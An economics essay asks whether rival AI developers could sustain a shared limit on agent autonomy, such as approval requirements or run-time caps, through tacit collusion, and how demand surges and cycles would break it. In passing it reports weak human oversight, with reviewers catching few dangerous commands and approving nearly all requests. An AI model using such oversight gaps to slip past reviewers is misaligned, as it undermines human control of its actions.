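# Demand growth, booms and busts: can AI developers sustain a shared limit on agent autonomy?

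## When can rival AI developers keep to a shared limit on agent autonomy?

Rival firms sometimes hold back from competing on price, or on some other feature of what they sell, without an enforceable contract. Economists call this collusion when each firm holds back because it expects the others to retaliate if it stops, and tacit collusion when the firms also have no explicit agreement. The theory was originally about prices. Its main result is that restraint can last if the same firms meet in the same market repeatedly and put enough weight on later profit. Much of the research since the 1980s is about how that result changes when demand surges, grows or falls.

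Companies that develop AI agents may face a version of the same problem. Several of them might prefer that no agent on the market work for hours without a person's approval, while each could win customers by being the only one to sell an agent that does. Like a member of a price cartel, a developer tempted to exceed the limit has to weigh a gain now against a loss later, though it is less clear than in a cartel that there would be any loss.

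### Agents and autonomy limits

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. How much an agent does unprompted depends partly on its ability and partly on what its developer permits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role, from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5.

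A shared autonomy limit restricts what several developers' agents may do without human approval. The simplest would require a person to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, worked that way by default until August 2026. Since then, an automated check has reviewed actions in new sessions on most individual and team plans, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

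Developers could also cap unsupervised run time, for example at thirty minutes. Such a cap would affect few sessions, though probably the most ambitious ones. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the 99.9th percentile had grown in about three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. Alternatively, developers could require a person's consent before an agent alters a live database or sends customer data outside the company. Claude Code's automated check already has a similar rule. It is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must switch modes or run the command by hand.

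These are one company's settings, which it can change at any time. They would become a shared limit only if rivals kept to the same restriction, each partly because it expected the others to abandon the restriction if it did. A developer deviates when it lifts the limit while its rivals still keep it. The rivals then punish the deviation, in the simplest case by all lifting the limit permanently too.

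### Present gain against future loss

If developers competed only once, a shared limit on agent autonomy would fail, because each would earn more by lifting it while the others kept to it, and would face no consequences afterwards. Repeated competition changes this incentive, because a developer that lifts the limit must later deal with rivals that saw it do so.

The idea of punishing a deviator by returning to ordinary competition comes from James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues set two requirements for any punishment. The deviator must lose more from it than it gained by deviating, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to carry it out once the deviation has happened. A return to competition easily meets the second requirement,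 because competing is each firm's best course when it expects the others to compete. Lifting an autonomy limit also meets it if a developer whose rivals have all lifted the limit does better by following them than by keeping the limit alone. This is likely wherever customers prefer the less restricted agent.

A return to competition may not hurt the deviator enough to deter it, and firms have at times gone further. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case, *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one targeted rival's vessels. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture chapter *Application: Implicit Cartels* covers "carrot and stick" strategies, in which firms punish bad behaviour harshly and reward a return to good behaviour. Having all rivals permanently lift the limit is a milder punishment than either, but it requires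 very little coordination.

The weight a firm gives to a later loss depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures what a unit of profit one period from now is worth today. A firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per period has δ = 1/(1 + R), so a rate of 25% gives δ = 0.8. A firm that doubts it will still be in the market next period has a lower δ than the interest rate alone would imply.

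A period is best defined as the time rivals need to respond. Slow responses make restraint harder. Ivaldi and colleagues show that two firms which fix their prices for k periods at a time need a δ of at least (1/2)^(1/k), so the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.79 when a price cut goes unanswered for three periods instead of one. Software defaults change quickly by the standards of most industries. Anthropic announced its new default on 7 August 2026 and began applying it on 14 August. A rival with a comparable mode ready could presumably respond within weeks, while one that still had to build the safeguards might need much longer.

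### The price-setting benchmark

Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same unit cost and all charge the same high price. Let M be the profit the whole industry earns in a period while they do so, and let demand be constant, so that M stays the same. Each firm earns M/n per period. The value today of keeping to the high price for ever is

M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / (n(1 − δ)),

because the series in brackets sums to 1/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts the others by a trifle takes every customer and earns practically the whole of M, once. From the next period on, price competition drives the price down to cost and nobody earns anything. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good as undercutting if

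M / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which rearranges to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. Ivaldi and colleagues also express this result as an interest rate. For n firms, collusion survives as long as the rate per period is no higher than 1/(n − 1), which is 100% for two firms and 50% for three. Adding firms makes collusion harder to sustain because each firm has a smaller share, so it has more to gain by taking the whole market and less to lose when the high price collapses.

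The condition does not depend on M, because a larger market increases the gain from breaking the limit and the later loss in the same proportion. A shared limit is therefore no harder to sustain in a large market than in a small one. A change in market size over time can matter, but constant demand rules that out.

The same boundary applies outside pricing, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) scales the payoffs so that defecting against a cooperator yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. Cooperation can then last only if it yields at least 1 − δ per round. Setting the cooperative payoff to 1/n gives the pricing result.

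### The condition for an autonomy limit

The pricing benchmark is extreme at both ends, since the deviator takes everything and the punishment leaves nothing. A developer that lifted an autonomy limit alone would win some of its rivals' customers but hardly all of them, and developers would go on earning money after everyone had lifted it. A more general condition needs three shares of market size, where market size (M) now means industry profit in a period when every firm keeps the limit:

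- 1/n, what each developer earns while all keep the limit;
- d, what a deviator earns in the one period before its rivals respond;
- w, what each developer earns per period once all have lifted the limit.

Market size may also change over time. Write M₀ for its value today and M₁, M₂ and so on for later periods. The future-to-present ratio is

F = (δM₁ + δ²M₂ + δ³M₃ + …) / M₀,

the discounted sum of all future market sizes divided by today's. With constant demand it equals δ/(1 − δ).

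Measured in units of today's market size, keeping the limit is worth (1/n)(1 + F) to each developer. Deviating is worth d now and wF later. The limit holds if (1/n)(1 + F) ≥ d + wF. Collecting the terms in F gives F(1/n − w) ≥ d − 1/n, and if w is smaller than 1/n, dividing through gives

F ≥ T, where T = (d − 1/n) / (1/n − w).

The required ratio, T, is the deviator's one-period gain divided by what the deviator loses in each later period. Setting d = 1 and w = 0 gives the pricing benchmark, where T = n − 1. With constant demand, the condition is then δ/(1 − δ) ≥ n − 1, which is equivalent to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

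The running example in this section uses illustrative numbers, not estimates from data. Four developers share the market equally, so each earns 0.25 of market size under the limit. A deviator earns d = 0.40, each developer earns w = 0.20 after all have lifted the limit, and δ = 0.8. Deviating gains a developer 0.15 at first and loses it 0.05 in each later period, so T = 0.15/0.05 = 3. With constant demand, F = 0.8/0.2 = 4, which exceeds T, so the limit holds.

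The limit holds only narrowly. Keeping it is worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 to each developer, and breaking it is worth 0.40 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.20. The limit would fail if d rose above 0.45, if w rose above 0.2125 or if δ fell below 0.75. The threshold for δ is the same for four price-setting firms, but only by coincidence. A price-cutter among four gains 0.75 and later loses 0.25 per period, each five times the corresponding amount in the example, so the ratio of gain to loss is the same.

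Meeting the condition does not guarantee that a limit will emerge. Farrell, in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, notes that repeated-game theory explains how firms keep to and enforce a common understanding, but assumes they have already reached one. Ivaldi and colleagues add that firms may compete in every period as if it were the last, even where they could have sustained monopoly prices. If F is below T, though, the threat that every developer will lift the limit will not stop individual developers from breaking it.

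### Does the limit raise joint profit?

Price-fixers always lose when their collusion ends, because they chose a high price that brings in more profit than competition does. For them, w is below 1/n by construction. For developers who share an autonomy limit, it need not be. Once all n developers have lifted the limit, the industry earns n × w of market size, which is less than 1 only if the limit was raising their joint profit. The running example assumes that it was, with w at 0.20, so industry profit falls by a fifth when everyone lifts the limit.

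There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Many customers value an agent that can work through the night more than one that keeps stopping for permission, and a more useful product attracts more buyers. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted the automated check ship about 25% more code changes. Users also seem to want more autonomy as they get used to the product. In Anthropic's earlier study, newcomers used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of Claude Code sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Neither figure measures profit, and competition might lower prices until customers receive the whole benefit. But if developers keep even part of it and face no offsetting costs, w is above 1/n.

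In that case, the deviator gains in the first period and in later ones, because it earns more in a market without the limit than it did under it. If w exactly equals 1/n, it keeps the first-period gain and loses nothing later. In either case, the threat that all rivals will lift the limit deters no developer, whatever the discount factor. Demand growth cannot help, because there is no later loss for it to enlarge. The developers would need another punishment, such as a price war, or an outside authority.

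The approach to that point is steep. The table varies w and keeps the other numbers of the running example.

| w | Industry profit after all lift the limit (share of market size) | Required ratio T | Lowest δ that sustains the limit, constant demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.22 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 or more | 1.00 or more | none | none |

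*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) presents an AI-race game for human players that shows how risk can bring w back down. Two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each earns 1 if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe, while a lone unsafe player earns 2.4 and leaves the other with 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock. Both players earn more when both play unsafe than when both play safe.

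The players also compete for a final prize, and a winner who has played unsafe risks a setback that wipes out all their earnings. Over a game of average length, two players who always play safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always play unsafe can each expect 68 units multiplied by the chance of avoiding the setback. That comes to about 61 units if the risk of a setback is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60%. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once the risk exceeds about 13%.

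The risk in this game falls on the player who takes it, but Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that many real safety failures harm other people instead. This distinction is crucial for the incentive condition. If an agent destroys a stranger's records and its developer pays nothing and loses no customers, w does not change, however bad the damage.

Accidents therefore lower w to the extent that developers bear the losses, most directly through liability. Liability also lowers d, because a deviator is answerable for its own agents from the first day. In the running example, taking 0.05 off both d and w reduces T from 3 to 1. If trust falls only after unrestricted agents have become common, the first developer to lift the limit escapes that loss for a while, so w falls but d does not. Taking 0.05 off w alone reduces T from 3 to 1.5. Regulation could have a similar effect if governments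 responded to every developer lifting the limit with rules that cost the industry more than the limit had.

Developers that have all lifted the limit may also have to spend heavily on computing capacity or hurried releases to keep up with one another, and end up with the same market shares as before. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence. Under some market conditions, the firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Racing can thus be a punishment that is very harmful to everyone and still fully credible, as a shared limit requires.

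In principle, breaking the limit could harm a developer so much that no punishment is needed to deter it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If a disaster would be nine times as bad for a side as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough that neither side wants to build while the other holds off. Each side then needs only assurance that the other will hold off. In the terms used above, d has fallen below 1/n. This condition seems unlikely to hold for limits on run time or approval, because the typical accident is a deleted database or a leaked file and most sessions end without one.

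Progress in safety may make the limit harder to sustain. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review an agent's commands and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If such checks make unrestricted agents less accident-prone, developers have less to fear from a market without the limit. Then w rises, and the threat of ending up in that market does less to keep developers to the limit.

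### Harm to customers and harm to the public

Collusion has a bad name because it harms third parties. The published version of *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as raising profit at consumers' expense. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines it as firms earning more, and a third party ending up worse off, than under competition. An autonomy limit that protected the public would not be collusion in that sense, but it would still last only if F were at least T. That condition contains only the developers' own profits, so the limit's effect on outsiders makes no difference to whether it lasts.

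Firms have colluded on product features before, and in one prominent case this harmed the public. Ivaldi and colleagues judged in 2003 that collusion on research and development was very unlikely, because firms can hardly monitor each other's projects. In 2021 the European Commission found that five German carmakers had done something close to it by colluding to limit their use of technology that could clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, as DW reported in *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). The law firm Ashurst notes in *The car emission cleaning cartel* that the Commission had never before treated a limit on technical development as a cartel, and that European antitrust rules can permit competitors to cooperate on sustainability when the cooperation is pro-competitive.

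An autonomy limit could fall on either side of that line, depending on its content. A shared rule that a person must approve every action may provide little protection. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the requests they see, and that its testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If an automated check does better, developers who agreed to use only manual approval would be withholding the safer technology, much as the carmakers did.

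## Why would a surge in demand break the limit?

If demand is constant, a larger market raises the gain from cheating and the later loss in the same proportion. A temporary surge raises the gain more than the loss, because the firm cheats while demand is high but is punished later, when demand has probably returned to normal.

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, then economists at MIT, built a model of collusion on this observation. They presented it in a working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), and published it as *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986). In their model, a boom is a period of high demand after which firms expect demand to return to its average.

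### A surge that every firm can see

In the simplest version of the model, n firms sell the same product at the same constant unit cost. At the start of each period, they all learn how strong demand is, then set their prices simultaneously. The firm with the lowest price serves as much of the market as it wants, and every firm learns what the others charged. Demand in each period is an independent draw from the same distribution, so strong demand in one period doesn't help predict demand in the next.

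If any firm undercuts the others, all of them charge no more than cost from then on. Rotemberg and Saloner chose a permanent punishment because it is the largest credible threat, and firms never have to carry it out if it deters undercutting. They concede that it is less convincing in an industry whose members change over time, so they use lower discount factors in their numerical examples.

If today's market size, measured at the monopoly price, is M, a firm that undercuts the others gains M − M/n, or M(n − 1)/n, which rises in proportion to today's demand. The firm then loses its share of all future collusive profit, a loss with an expected discounted value of K. Because future demand is independent of today's, K is the same in a busy period as in a slack one.

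### The cutoff

Firms can charge the monopoly price today only if the gain from undercutting is no larger than the loss, that is, if M(n − 1)/n ≤ K. This gives a cutoff for market size:

M* = nK/(n − 1).

When demand takes M above M*, the firms can still collude, but at a lower price. The best they can do is to cut the common price until the industry's profit is M*, which makes undercutting just unprofitable. In every period, the industry therefore earns M or M*, whichever is smaller. Each firm's expected discounted future profit is

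K = δ/(1 − δ) × E[min(M, M*)]/n,

where E stands for the average over all possible levels of demand.

The two equations depend on each other. The future profit at stake determines the cutoff, and the cutoff determines how much profit the firms will make in future booms. Substituting one into the other gives

E[min(M, M*)]/M* = (n − 1)(1 − δ)/δ.

As M* rises from the lowest possible market size to the highest, the left-hand side falls from 1 to the ratio of average to highest market size. A cutoff therefore exists within the range of demand only if the right-hand side lies between those two values. These two bounds give Rotemberg and Saloner's two conditions.

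The right-hand side is below 1 if δ > 1 − 1/n, so there cannot be too many firms for a given discount factor. Otherwise, every firm wants to cheat even when demand is at its weakest. The same threshold applies when demand is constant, and Glenn Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, note that no collusion is possible below it.

The other condition is that demand varies enough. The highest market size, divided by the average, must exceed δ/((1 − δ)(n − 1)). Otherwise, the firms can charge the monopoly price in every period, even in booms. For four firms with δ = 0.8, the critical value is 4/3, so demand in the strongest boom must be more than a third above average to meet the condition. With more firms or a lower δ, the critical value falls, and the firms can sustain the monopoly price in fewer periods.

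### Two firms and two levels of demand

Ivaldi and colleagues give a two-firm example in which demand is either 1 + ε or 1 − ε with equal probability, so it averages 1. In a boom, a firm that undercuts its rival gains (1 + ε)/2. It then loses half of average industry profit in every later period, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) × 1/2 today. Full collusion survives the boom if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + ε, which rearranges to δ ≥ (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

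Without fluctuations, ε is 0 and the threshold is 0.50. If demand swings by half in either direction, ε is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.60. The threshold cannot exceed two thirds, because ε cannot exceed 1.

Two firms with a discount factor between 0.50 and 0.60 can still collude in part. Tore Nilssen's lecture notes, *Dynamic oligopoly theory*, give a formula for the most the industry can earn in a boom, which is 0.5δ/(2 − 3δ) when ε = 0.5. At δ = 0.60, the firms earn the full 1.5. At 0.58 they earn only about 1.12, at 0.55 about 0.79, and at 0.50 no more than the 0.5 they earn in a slack period.

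Profit falls this quickly because each price cut weakens the threat that supports collusion. Suppose δ is 0.55. If the firms could count on full profit in all later booms, they could sustain an industry profit of 1.22 in the present one. But the same temptation to cheat will force them to hold profit down in those booms too. They therefore have less to lose by cheating now and must cut the price further, until profit settles at 0.79.

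### What "price war" means here

In the main version of Rotemberg and Saloner's model, all the firms lower their prices together when demand surges because they know that a higher price would not hold, and they raise them again when demand subsides. No firm cheats or retaliates, whereas a price war in the everyday sense is a fight that starts when one firm undercuts another. In the notes, Nilssen asks whether the model's price cuts are a price war at all.

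The price may even be lower in a boom than in a slack period. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, gives an example of two firms with no costs, where the monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high. If δ is above 0.595, the firms can charge the monopoly price in both states. As δ falls below that, the boom price drops, and below 0.583 it is less than 3. At δ = 0.55, the firms charge about 1.70 in a boom and 3 otherwise, but they still earn more in the boom because they sell much more.

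The theory does not require prices to fall in a boom, however. *On prices' cyclical behaviour in oligopolistic markets* (Lambertini and Marattin, 2021) studies firms whose products differ. Such firms charge more than cost even when they compete, and their competitive price rises with demand, so the price can go up just as collusion collapses if the boom is large enough. The boom reduces the degree of collusion, meaning how far firms hold back compared with ordinary competition. Similarly, agents might run for longer during a surge simply because customers gave them longer tasks, even if no developer had loosened a limit.

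Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that must either charge the monopoly price or compete fully. They find this restriction plausible because it makes the firms' strategies much simpler. Once demand rises past the cutoff, each firm competes because it expects the others to. The price drops sharply to cost, then rises again when demand falls back below the cutoff. This looks more like a price war, but no firm has cheated or been punished.

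The simpler arrangement is also more fragile. Firms that earn nothing extra in booms have less to lose by cheating at other times, so they can collude in fewer periods. In the two-firm example with δ = 0.55, they cannot collude at all, because a firm that cheats in a slack period gains 0.25, while its share of profit from all future slack periods is worth only about 0.15. The same firms could collude in every period if they could settle on a lower price in booms.

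### Graded and all-or-nothing autonomy limits

An autonomy limit can be graded or all-or-nothing. A cap on unsupervised run time is graded, because developers can loosen it by degrees, for example from thirty minutes to two hours. A rule that a person must approve every action is closer to all-or-nothing, although developers could exempt some kinds of action. In a surge, developers would loosen a graded limit just enough to remove the temptation to break it, whereas they would suspend an all-or-nothing limit and restore it afterwards.

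The running example shows when this would happen. Lifting the limit alone gains a developer 0.15 of market size at first and costs it 0.05 in each later period, so the required ratio T is 3. With δ = 0.8 and independent surges, the future-to-present ratio is

F = 4 × average demand/current demand.

The limit holds if F is at least 3, so it fails once current demand exceeds its average by more than a third.

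This calculation assumes that the deviator's share stays at 0.40 during the surge. If most of the surge comes from new customers who have not yet chosen a developer, a less restricted agent might win more of them. With a share of 0.42, T would be 3.4, and a surge of 18% above average would be enough to break the limit.

Whether the limit holds at other times depends on how often surges occur. Suppose market size is normally 100 and doubles to 200 in a surge. If one period in ten is a surge, average market size is 110. A developer that deviates during a surge gains 0.15 × 200 = 30 and later loses 0.05 × 4 × 110 = 22, so an all-or-nothing limit fails in the surge. A developer that deviates in a normal period gains only 0.15 × 100 = 15 and loses what the limit would have earned it in later normal periods, 0.05 × 4 × 90 = 18. The limit therefore holds in normal periods even though developers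 expect to suspend it in surges.

An all-or-nothing limit can survive occasional suspensions but not frequent ones. If three periods in ten are surges, the loss falls to 0.05 × 4 × 70 = 14, which is less than the gain of 15, so the limit fails in normal periods too.

A graded limit does better, and a fully graded one stays at full strength in normal periods in every row of the table. The table is based on the assumption that halving the limit's strictness halves both the gain from breaking it and the extra profit the limit brings each developer.

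| Share of periods with a surge | All-or-nothing limit, normal periods | All-or-nothing limit, surges | Strictness of a graded limit in surges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | kept | suspended | 69% |
| 20% | kept | suspended | 73% |
| 30% | fails | fails | 78% |
| 40% | fails | fails | 86% |
| 50% | kept | kept | 100% |

The limit recovers in the last row because surges have become so common that a market size of 200 is only a third above the average of 150.

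The proportional assumption holds exactly for the price-setting firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's basic model, but may be wrong for agents. If customers mainly want an agent that can work through the night, raising the cap from thirty minutes to two hours would barely reduce what a developer could gain by breaking the limit. Developers would have to loosen the limit almost completely to remove the temptation, so a graded limit would be little better than an all-or-nothing one. They would also have to agree on how much to loosen it at each level of demand, which would be hard without talking to each other.

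Customers benefit when a price cartel weakens in a boom, but the public may lose some protection when an autonomy limit weakens in a surge, which is also when the most agents are at work.

### How large must the surge be?

The figure of a third above average, which seems small for a surge, depends heavily on the discount factor, δ. Rivals might respond to a changed software setting within weeks, and a δ of 0.8 over so short a period would mean that developers discount the future extremely steeply.

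More patient developers could withstand much larger surges. With δ = 0.95, the ratio of future to present is 19 when demand is at its average, so the limit would fail only if current demand exceeded about 6.3 times its average (19/3). Patience would help less if the limit added very little to profit. Raising w, each developer's share once all have lifted the limit, from 0.20 to 0.24 raises T from 3 to 15, and a surge of 27% is then enough to break the limit even at δ = 0.95. Surges are therefore mainly a danger to limits that are already close to failing.

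The length of the surge matters too. If rivals need three weeks to respond, a developer that breaks the limit gains from demand over those three weeks, so a one-day spike adds little to its total gain.

### Costs, quantities and what firms can see

Rotemberg and Saloner's clearest result requires a constant unit cost, so that a firm that undercuts its rivals can profitably serve every customer it attracts. They qualify the result for firms whose marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, rises with output. These firms stop selling once an extra unit costs more than the price, which limits what they can gain by cheating. If rivals also won't serve all the demand at their own price, a firm may cheat by charging more than they do.

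A stronger boom can make collusion easier if marginal cost rises so steeply that a cheating firm would not serve the whole market. Suppose the firms keep their common price unchanged as demand grows. The cheater's profit stays the same, because it was already selling as much as it wanted to at that price. The profit from cooperating rises, so cheating becomes less tempting. Cheating still becomes more tempting if the firms raise their price to the monopoly level each time demand grows.

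In their numerical example with five firms, the collusive price rises with demand at first, then falls, then rises again once demand is so strong that a cheater could not profitably serve it all. A developer short of computing capacity would be in a similar position, because it could not run agents for all the customers it would attract by lifting the limit.

The result is also weaker when firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. A firm that expands its output lowers the price of the units it was already selling. In a boom it has more of those units, so it loses more by expanding. Rotemberg and Saloner construct a case in which, for this reason, higher demand reduces the temptation to cheat. But they find that higher demand always increases the temptation when the demand and cost curves are straight lines. Lifting an autonomy limit seems closer to undercutting on price,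 because a developer can offer the less restricted agent to everyone at once.

Firms must also agree on whether a surge is happening. Ye simulated pairs of pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error while demand varied randomly between high and low. At δ = 0.76, about half of the simulations ended with lower prices in high demand than in low demand, averaging about 1.05 and 2.11 respectively. When only one algorithm could observe demand, the other could not distinguish its lower prices in booms from cheating, and retaliated. The pair then settled on low prices at both levels of demand, and profits were 43% lower than when both could observe demand.

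These simulations support the theory only in part. In Ye's set-up, firms with δ = 0.76 should be able to charge the monopoly price even in booms. Cheating would also have been profitable in about 55% of Ye's tests of the pattern with lower boom prices, so the threat of punishment did not hold that pattern in place. At δ = 0.96, the most common outcome was a constant price sustained by punishment. Still, the difficulty with one-sided information could easily arise among AI developers. Each knows how busy its own agents are but may know little about its rivals' customers. If a developer loosens the limit in response to a surge, a rival that has not noticed the surge could mistake this for cheating.

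### A surge with no news about the future

The result depends above all on the surge revealing nothing about later demand. Rotemberg and Saloner write in their conclusion that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those good periods might well be enough to keep them colluding now. They still thought their model fitted several real industries, citing railroads in the 1880s, American carmakers in 1955 and cement producers.

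In the running example, suppose demand doubles and everyone expects it to return to its old average next period. F falls from 4 to 2, below the required 3, and the limit fails. If demand instead doubles permanently, today's market and all future markets grow by the same proportion, so F stays at 4 and the limit holds.

The same jump in sales can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what developers believe caused it. A rush to repair a newly disclosed software flaw could bring a month of exceptional demand and give each developer a strong reason to lift the limit before the rush ended. If the extra demand came from companies that had adopted agents permanently, a developer that broke the limit would also be risking larger future profits.

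## Why would an expected fall in demand break it?

A temporary surge in demand strains a shared limit because developers expect it to pass. Even when demand is ordinary, an expected fall can still leave developers with little to lose by breaking the limit, if they all know that the market is about to shrink. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, the economists John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington (1991) modeled this effect for firms that collude on price. They assumed that firms know the whole future path of demand, whereas Rotemberg and Saloner had assumed that firms can't infer anything about later demand from today's.

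### A cycle that every firm foresees

As in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, the firms sell the same product at the same constant unit cost, and undercutting ends all later profit. Demand repeats a fixed cycle forever, rising from its lowest level to a single peak and then falling back. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, uses the same kind of cycle and notes that it can rise slowly and fall fast, or the reverse.

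The word "boom" has caused some confusion. Rotemberg and Saloner use it for a period of high demand, while Fabra, following Haltiwanger and Harrington, uses it for a period in which demand is going to rise. A month just after the peak, when sales are still strong, is therefore a boom under the first definition and a recession under the second.

### Two dates with the same demand

If demand is the same on two dates, one while it is rising and one while it is falling, a firm gains the same amount by undercutting its rivals on either date, because that gain depends only on current demand. Over a full cycle, the same periods follow both dates, but the periods of low demand come sooner when demand is falling and those of high demand come later. Because discounting gives the nearest periods the most weight, the firm's later loss from undercutting is smaller when demand is falling, which makes undercutting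 more tempting.

Suppose the four developers of the running example face a cycle of six periods, in which market size is 70, 100, 130, 150, 145 and 100 before it returns to 70. A developer that lifts the limit alone still gains 0.15 of market size at first and loses 0.05 of it in each later period, so the limit holds where F is at least 3. The gains, losses and values of F in the table are for δ = 0.8, except in the last column, which is for slightly less patient developers and is used later.

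| Period | Market size | Demand next period | Gain from deviating | Later loss | F | Strictness of a graded limit if δ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | rises | 10.5 | 23.8 | 6.79 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | rises | 15.0 | 24.7 | 4.94 | 99% |
| 3 | 130 | rises | 19.5 | 24.4 | 3.75 | 76% |
| 4 | 150 | falls | 22.5 | 23.0 | 3.06 | 65% |
| 5 | 145 | falls | 21.8 | 21.4 | 2.96 | 66% |
| 6 | 100 | falls | 15.0 | 21.8 | 4.36 | 94% |

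Market size is 100 in both period 2 and period 6, so a developer that deviates gains 15 in either one. It later loses 24.7 if it deviates in period 2, but only 21.8 if it deviates in period 6.

*Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle* (Khan and Strathearn, 2018) proves the comparison for firms that choose how much to produce and still earn an ordinary competitive profit after collusion ends. The comparison therefore does not require price competition or a punishment that wipes out all profit. The paper uses a straight-line demand curve, and its profit formulas imply a required ratio of T = (n + 1)²/(4n), which is about 1.1 for two firms and 1.6 for four. Demand does not appear in this formula, so T stays the same throughout the cycle and only F changes.

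An autonomy limit behaves in the same way as long as the shares d and w stay constant over the cycle, but they might not. Fabra shows that scarce capacity can reverse the result, because the punishment then hurts less when demand is high.

### The hardest moment

A developer gains most from breaking the limit when demand peaks, because the gain rises with current demand. The peak isn't necessarily the hardest time to keep the limit, though, because the loss from breaking it also varies. The general result is that the hardest time never comes just before demand rises.

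To see why, write F₀ for this period's ratio and F₁ for the next period's. The two are linked by

F₀ = δ × (M₁/M₀) × (1 + F₁).

F must be lowest at the peak or during the fall. Suppose instead that it were lowest in a period just before a rise. Then F₁ would be at least as large as F₀, and M₁ would be larger than M₀, so F₀ would have to exceed δ(1 + F₀). This would make F₀ greater than δ/(1 − δ), the value of F when demand is constant. But F is below δ/(1 − δ) at the peak, because no later market is larger than the one at the peak and most are smaller, so F₀ could not be the lowest value.

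Economists have summarised Haltiwanger and Harrington's finding in slightly different ways. Haltiwanger and Harrington write in their abstract that firms find it hardest to collude during recessions. Bernhardt and Rastad (2014), in *Country Cartels*, place the hardest point at the peak, and Ivaldi and colleagues place it at the start of a recession, when demand is still high but already declining. The hardest point depends on the shape of the cycle and on how patient the firms are. In the table, the limit just survives the peak and fails one period later, when demand has barely fallen but is about to shrink by almost a third. If δ were 0.95, F would be lowest at the peak itself, but at 14.6 it would still be well above the required 3.

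### Prices over the cycle

Firms that can't sustain the monopoly price can again settle on a lower one. Haltiwanger and Harrington find that, at the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. For a range of discount factors, the price also moves in the opposite direction to demand. In their simulations, prices are more likely to rise while demand falls than to fall while demand rises.

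The last column of the table shows a similar pattern for a graded autonomy limit, under the same proportional assumption as before. At δ = 0.76, developers can keep the limit at 99% of full strictness when market size is 100 and rising, but only at 94% when it is 100 and falling. They loosen the limit as the peak approaches, then tighten it again while demand is still falling. At δ = 0.8, loosening the limit to 98% in period 5 is enough to remove the temptation to break it, and the limit stays at full strictness in the other five periods.

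An all-or-nothing limit does far worse. The values of F in the table include the profit from every later period, so if developers expect to suspend the limit in period 5, they have less to lose by breaking it earlier. Excluding period 5 reduces F from 3.06 to 2.01 in period 4 and from 3.75 to 2.78 in period 3, and the limit fails in both. The remaining profit is then too small to sustain the limit in periods 1, 2 and 6. A shortfall of about 1% in period 5 therefore makes the limit fail in all six periods.

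This is an extreme case because F is so close to the threshold. If F were well above 3 throughout the cycle, either kind of limit would last. But the case shows that a predictable lapse can be more damaging than an occasional random one, because developers can foresee it and work backwards from it.

### A market that alternates between high and low demand

Ivaldi and colleagues reduce the cycle to its simplest form, with two price-setting firms and demand that alternates between 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The gain from undercutting at the high point is the same as with random shocks, (1 + ε)/2, but the losses now start with a poor period. Leaving out the common factor of one half, full collusion survives the high point if

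[δ(1 − ε) + δ²(1 + ε)] / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1 + ε.

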